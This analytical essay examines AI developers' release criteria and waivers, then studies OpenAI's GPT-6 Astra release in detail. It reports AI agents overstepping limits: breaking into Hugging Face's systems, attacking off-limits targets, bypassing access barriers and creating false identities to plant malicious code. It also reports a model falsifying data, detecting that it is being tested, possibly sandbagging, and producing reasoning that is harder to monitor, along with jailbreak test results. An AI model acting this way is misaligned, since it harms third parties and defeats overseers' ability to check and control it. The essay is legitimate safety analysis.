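If waivers are unrelated to whether the model is fit, the strict rule releases more unfit models than the looser one once the developer excuses more than about 1 failure in 25. If waivers go mostly to fit models that failed by bad luck, the strict rule with waivers releases fewer unfit models than the looser rule and also holds back fewer fit ones.

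The value of a waiver depends on what triggers it. A second test on new tasks gives information about the model, but a competitor's release does not, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's model any safer. xAI's weighing of benefits is between the two, since helping defenders reduces the harm from a model that also helps attackers, but commercial benefits would not reduce it.

A strict criterion has an advantage over a looser one if waivers are public and rare enough for people to notice. When a developer waives the strict criterion, people learn that the model failed it. Under the looser criterion, the same model would pass and the developer would have nothing to explain.

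### Fitting the list to the model

The opposite worry is that a developer with discretion over its criteria will shape them around the model it wants to release. Suppose a model is exactly at the margin on one of five criteria and certain to pass the other four. It has a 5% chance of release under a fixed list, but a 100% chance if the developer may drop one criterion after seeing the results.

No developer is known to have done anything so crude, but there are smaller, ambiguous cases. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to its security standard for that level. The old footnote excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the people the company had to protect against. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor and published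 it with the change marked. A reader still can't tell whether the old standard was a mistake or the company couldn't meet it in time.

A review that Anthropic published in October 2024 describes similar problems. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Its new policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic judged that all the shortfalls posed minimal risk, which is more plausible for the three-day delay than for the missing techniques.

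Developers have also used their discretion to be stricter, as Anthropic did when it applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution. A rule forbidding all changes after testing would have prevented this. A better rule would let developers add criteria at any time but remove or relax them only for the next model. Developers could replace a defective test with a better test of the same danger, using new tasks, and publish the results of both.

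### Registration, outside review and published reasons

Medicine guards against this sort of fitting mainly by having researchers register their endpoints before a trial begins. AI developers do part of this by publishing their frameworks, and anyone can look up in Anthropic's archive what its policy required on a given date. But a framework doesn't set out the exact tests and pass marks for the next model, so nobody could check each release against a dated plan the way the COMPare project checked drug trials.

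Outside review is patchy. Anthropic's policy requires it for Risk Reports in certain circumstances, by experts who have no major conflicts of interest and who see the report with few or no redactions. When the policy came out in February 2026, no current model required it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That danger is real, and METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

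Drug companies also have trade secrets, but the FDA sees them and decides whether to approve the drug, while METR can only publish an opinion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to go further by placing evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents, which would make it much harder to hide a failed test. Anthropic would still decide whether to release a model.

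Publishing reasons is the most developed protection. OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier model, Anthropic explains its amendments and its Risk Reports, and California now requires a justification for material changes. Developers seldom publish disagreement, however. When the FDA approved aducanumab, the public could see that it had gone against its outside advisers, but OpenAI's framework would not require it to publish its Safety Advisory Group's advice if leadership overruled the group.

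## A release with mixed results: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after rating it Critical for cyberattacks, a level none of its earlier models had reached. Under the company's either/or rule, Astra could no longer meet the cyber criterion by lacking the ability to carry out such attacks, so the release depended on its safeguards. Most of the evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same day.

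### From the first warning to the release

Earlier that summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this only a week later. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol (Astra's predecessor) and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it isolated its research systems and extended its monitoring. The pause delayed some of Astra's training.

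OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and on expert assessments. It then paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, and estimated that the monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August.

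On 1 September OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra's final rating was Critical and that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Outsiders got most of the evidence two days later, when the model was already available.

### Evidence of dangerous ability

A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it meets either of two conditions. OpenAI does not say which one Astra met, but its description of Astra matches the first, the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without help.

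Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from 41 known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On this test, Astra gained control of the program 31.5% of the time, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

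OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a real browser and a real operating system to attack, and supervised it without suggesting ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version. It took over the operating system within 12 hours.

The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

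OpenAI published no pass mark for any of these cyber tests, so the rating was a matter of judgement. OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating, because the first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems and its experts had tested two. It chose the more cautious reading, even though this required stronger safeguards.

### The tests with a pass mark

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI did publish limits, which it calls indicative thresholds. In every row of the table except the last, a higher score means a more capable model.

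| Biology test | Level it informs | Threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 55.8% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | High | 54% | 41.4% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | High | 80% | 63.3% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | High | 36.4% | 48.4% |
| Predicting how viral shells package | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Predicting how mutations change a protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
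| Predicting which animal cells a coronavirus enters | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting how a virus and its host evolve | Critical | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

OpenAI concluded that Astra was above the threshold on three of the four High tests, although the table shows it above on only two. The third tests hands-on knowledge, and Astra refused many of its questions. OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. It is right for a test of ability to presume danger in this way, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer.

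Astra scored below every threshold on the Critical tests. Three of the four tests were new and replaced two that OpenAI was retiring. OpenAI also published Astra's results on the two old tests, which were well below the old thresholds. It based the new thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and expects to change them. It doesn't say whether it set them before seeing Astra's scores.

OpenAI mentions one threshold for AI self-improvement without giving its value. Astra found the cause of 78% of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, which the company describes as below its threshold for High. With so few bugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 88%. Unless the threshold is above about 88%, the result does not rule out that Astra has reached it.

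### Resistance to misuse

Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The confidence intervals (88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol) do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models, so Sol scored worse than it would have on ordinary attacks. Half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise the attacks.

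Astra did slightly worse than Sol on two other cyber tests and better on a third. On a safety scale where 1 is perfect, Astra scored 0.970 on real chat requests, compared with 0.983 for Sol, and 0.992 on one set of simulated tasks, compared with 0.998. On a second, more realistic set of tasks, it scored 0.997, compared with 0.985 for Sol.

None of these figures had a published limit, but other companies' limits allow a rough comparison. Astra's 8.5% failure rate on jailbreaks is above xAI's limit of 5% on restricted queries, though xAI may use easier prompts. Meta gives 80% refusals or safe answers on the biology test BioTIER as an example of an adequate safeguard. The research organisation SecureBio found that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the BioTIER requests it should have refused. Its predecessor, Sol, refused 66.2%, so Astra would have narrowly passed a similar limit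 and Sol would have failed.

Refusal training is only the first layer, and the released product also has classifiers. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked the full system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing attacks. The company added protections against them and was still testing those protections against new attacks when it released the model.

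OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber features. At first, only a small group of testers would get them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A programme called Daybreak Blue then extends access to vetted defenders. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access. A criminal who took over a vetted account would therefore get far more help with attacks, and OpenAI requires individual members to use extra account security.

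### Unauthorised action

The test closest to the Hugging Face incident used the hardest problems from the same hacking benchmark. OpenAI placed a second, off-limits target nearby, which a model could attack to get the answer without solving the problem. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the off-limits target in 55.4% of runs (OpenAI's post of 1 September gives 56%), while Astra never did. In a slightly updated version of the test, Sol's rate was 59.6% and Astra's was still zero.

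OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs in its account of the test. It reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other AI agents in 0.2% of cases, which would require more than 400 runs. If all those runs were part of this test and were independent, zero attacks would put the true attack rate below about 0.75%. But many runs must have used the same few problems, and there were only two kinds of planted target, so the real uncertainty is larger. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

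Astra failed other tests of the same criterion. When it met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, it looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that might have stopped the model. Even so, Astra's result is far outside the 1% margin used in the earlier examples.

AISI tested Astra on difficult hacking problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. For example, it created false identities to get malicious code accepted into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require 628 runs with no more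 than two failures. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in the simulation. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, but AISI had not determined whether this was so by the time OpenAI published the card. AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated before they overstepped. A model that behaves well only when it believes its surroundings are real could therefore cause real harm by mistake.

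Apollo Research had three days to test the model. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be undergoing a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

### The property that got worse

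OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models.

OpenAI published no level of monitorability that Astra had to reach, so this was a reported finding, not a release criterion. It came close to being one, however, because OpenAI wrote in its 1 September post that its safeguards for such a model "must be able to rapidly detect and contain misaligned actions" that could do significant harm. This requirement has no numerical threshold, but it is harder to meet when a model is harder to monitor.

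OpenAI said it was still confident in releasing Astra because in its alignment tests the model was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. It also said it would not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit unless it had new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not named the limit. If it does, monitorability will become a criterion that can be passed in two ways, like the rest of OpenAI's rule.

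A developer under pressure to meet a fixed pass mark might train its model to write reasoning that looks readable and reassuring but reveals less. OpenAI is looking for training methods that avoid this. Until someone finds one, a developer could respond to a large drop in the measure by holding the model back and investigating, without training the model on the measure.

### Better than the last model, or good enough?

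OpenAI measured Astra against a limit mainly to decide how dangerous its abilities were. It mostly used a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether Astra's behaviour and safeguards were good enough. Sol is a convenient standard because users already had it, so replacing it with a better-behaved model might reduce harm. But Sol is also a low standard because it had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in, and it was much less capable than Astra.

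In one test, OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 of its own employees' past coding tasks in simulation. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra would therefore do more harm overall if its violations were, on average, more than about 2.1 times as harmful as Sol's. That is plausible for a model that can break into systems that Sol could not. Astra's rate is about 630 serious flags per million tasks of this kind, although OpenAI cautions that its employees' work differs from its customers'. OpenAI cannot determine whether that rate is acceptable by comparing Astra with Sol, and a limit would have required it to decide.

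### Whether the safeguards could fail together

OpenAI let good alignment results make up for weaker monitoring, but some of those results depend on monitoring. In the coding simulation, OpenAI identified misalignment by judging the model's reasoning. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor may have missed a larger share of its violations than of Sol's. The whole improvement would disappear if the monitor caught Astra's serious violations slightly less than half as often as Sol's. A difference that large is not the most likely explanation, because the examples OpenAI published involve visible actions, such as using a secret key without permission. The test with the off-limits target avoids this problem because its results depend on what the model did.

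The same weakness affects tests of ability. OpenAI acknowledged that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra deliberately doing badly on a test. The company has not reported any sign that Astra did this unprompted. But Astra passed the criteria for new biological weapons and self-improvement because it scored below the thresholds, so both passes rely on the assumption that it was trying.

After release, alignment and monitoring are the two main protections against unauthorised action, and they are likely to fail in the same cases. Suppose Astra attempts something seriously harmful in 1 of 10,000 tasks, and the monitor misses 10% of such attempts. If the failures are unrelated, an attempt gets through in 1 of 100,000 tasks. If the model conceals its purpose in half of the attempts, and the monitor misses 80% of those and 10% of the rest, an attempt gets through in about 1 of 22,000 tasks.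 OpenAI argues that highly destructive actions would still be detectable, whatever the model's reasoning contained. But the monitor runs alongside the model's work, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and it cannot automatically pause some requests made through OpenAI's API.

The protections against misuse look more independent. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to share weaknesses. The outside red teams also attacked all the layers at once, which measures how often the layers fail together, so there is no need to assume that their failures are unrelated.

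### All-must-pass or trade-off?

OpenAI applied an all-must-pass rule across the top-level risk categories. Astra was High on biological and chemical weapons, with safeguards in place; below High on self-improvement; and Critical on cyberattacks, with safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient. OpenAI did not use a good result in one category to excuse a failure in another, and it did not announce that it was using its clause on competitors' weaker safeguards.

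The cyber criterion required safeguards against both people misusing the model and the model acting without authority. For the second risk, monitoring had become weaker but alignment seemed to have improved, and OpenAI judged the combination to be sufficient. An all-must-pass rule would have stopped the release if it had required the new model to be no worse than the previous one on alignment and monitorability separately.

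The trade-off is defensible if monitoring is a backup, since a backup matters less when the main protection is better. That argument is weaker here because AISI and Apollo had both raised doubts about how far to trust the alignment results. OpenAI had those findings before the release and published them in the system card. Its Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on a longer internal report, which OpenAI keeps private because parts of it could help attackers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether that report contained stricter limits.

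### AISI's tests in December

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes attacks on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model, broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

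AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. A defended company would be harder to attack, and the public version of Astra should refuse to try.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven attempts, which puts its success rate under those conditions above 76%, with 95% confidence. This supports OpenAI's Critical rating, which had rested largely on two targets and the company's own staff. The result also shows how much the safeguards have to hold back if someone steals the model or gets around its refusals, but it isn't evidence about the safeguards themselves, on which the release depended. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber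 Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

### The argument over the release

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the company's case for releasing Astra. OpenAI says Astra resists misuse better than Sol, respects restrictions more reliably, and runs under monitoring that the company had previously used only internally. OpenAI also wants defenders to have the model so they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. It regards alignment as the main protection for a model released this widely and believes nothing can substitute for it.

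Critics focused on the difference between a model behaving well and people being able to check that it does. Patience (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's note from the day after the release, calls the decline in monitorability real. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that a safer model is not necessarily easier to monitor. Gooding, of the security firm Socket, finds something unintentionally comical in how OpenAI's announcement compares Astra with Sol. Gooding's article, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, also stresses that independent tests found Astra exceeding the scope of its tasks.

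The criticism is strongest where OpenAI relied on the model's alignment to excuse weaker monitoring, because it depended most there on evidence that outsiders had questioned. The criticism is weaker as an argument that OpenAI hid the problem, because OpenAI listed the loss of monitorability among the most important facts about the release on release day, and nearly all the evidence against its decision comes from its own system card.

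In August OpenAI had promised to revise its Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and release, but it gave no date. It assessed Astra under the existing framework, as it did two smaller models released on 22 September. The limit on monitorability that it promised in the system card would be a natural addition to the revised framework.
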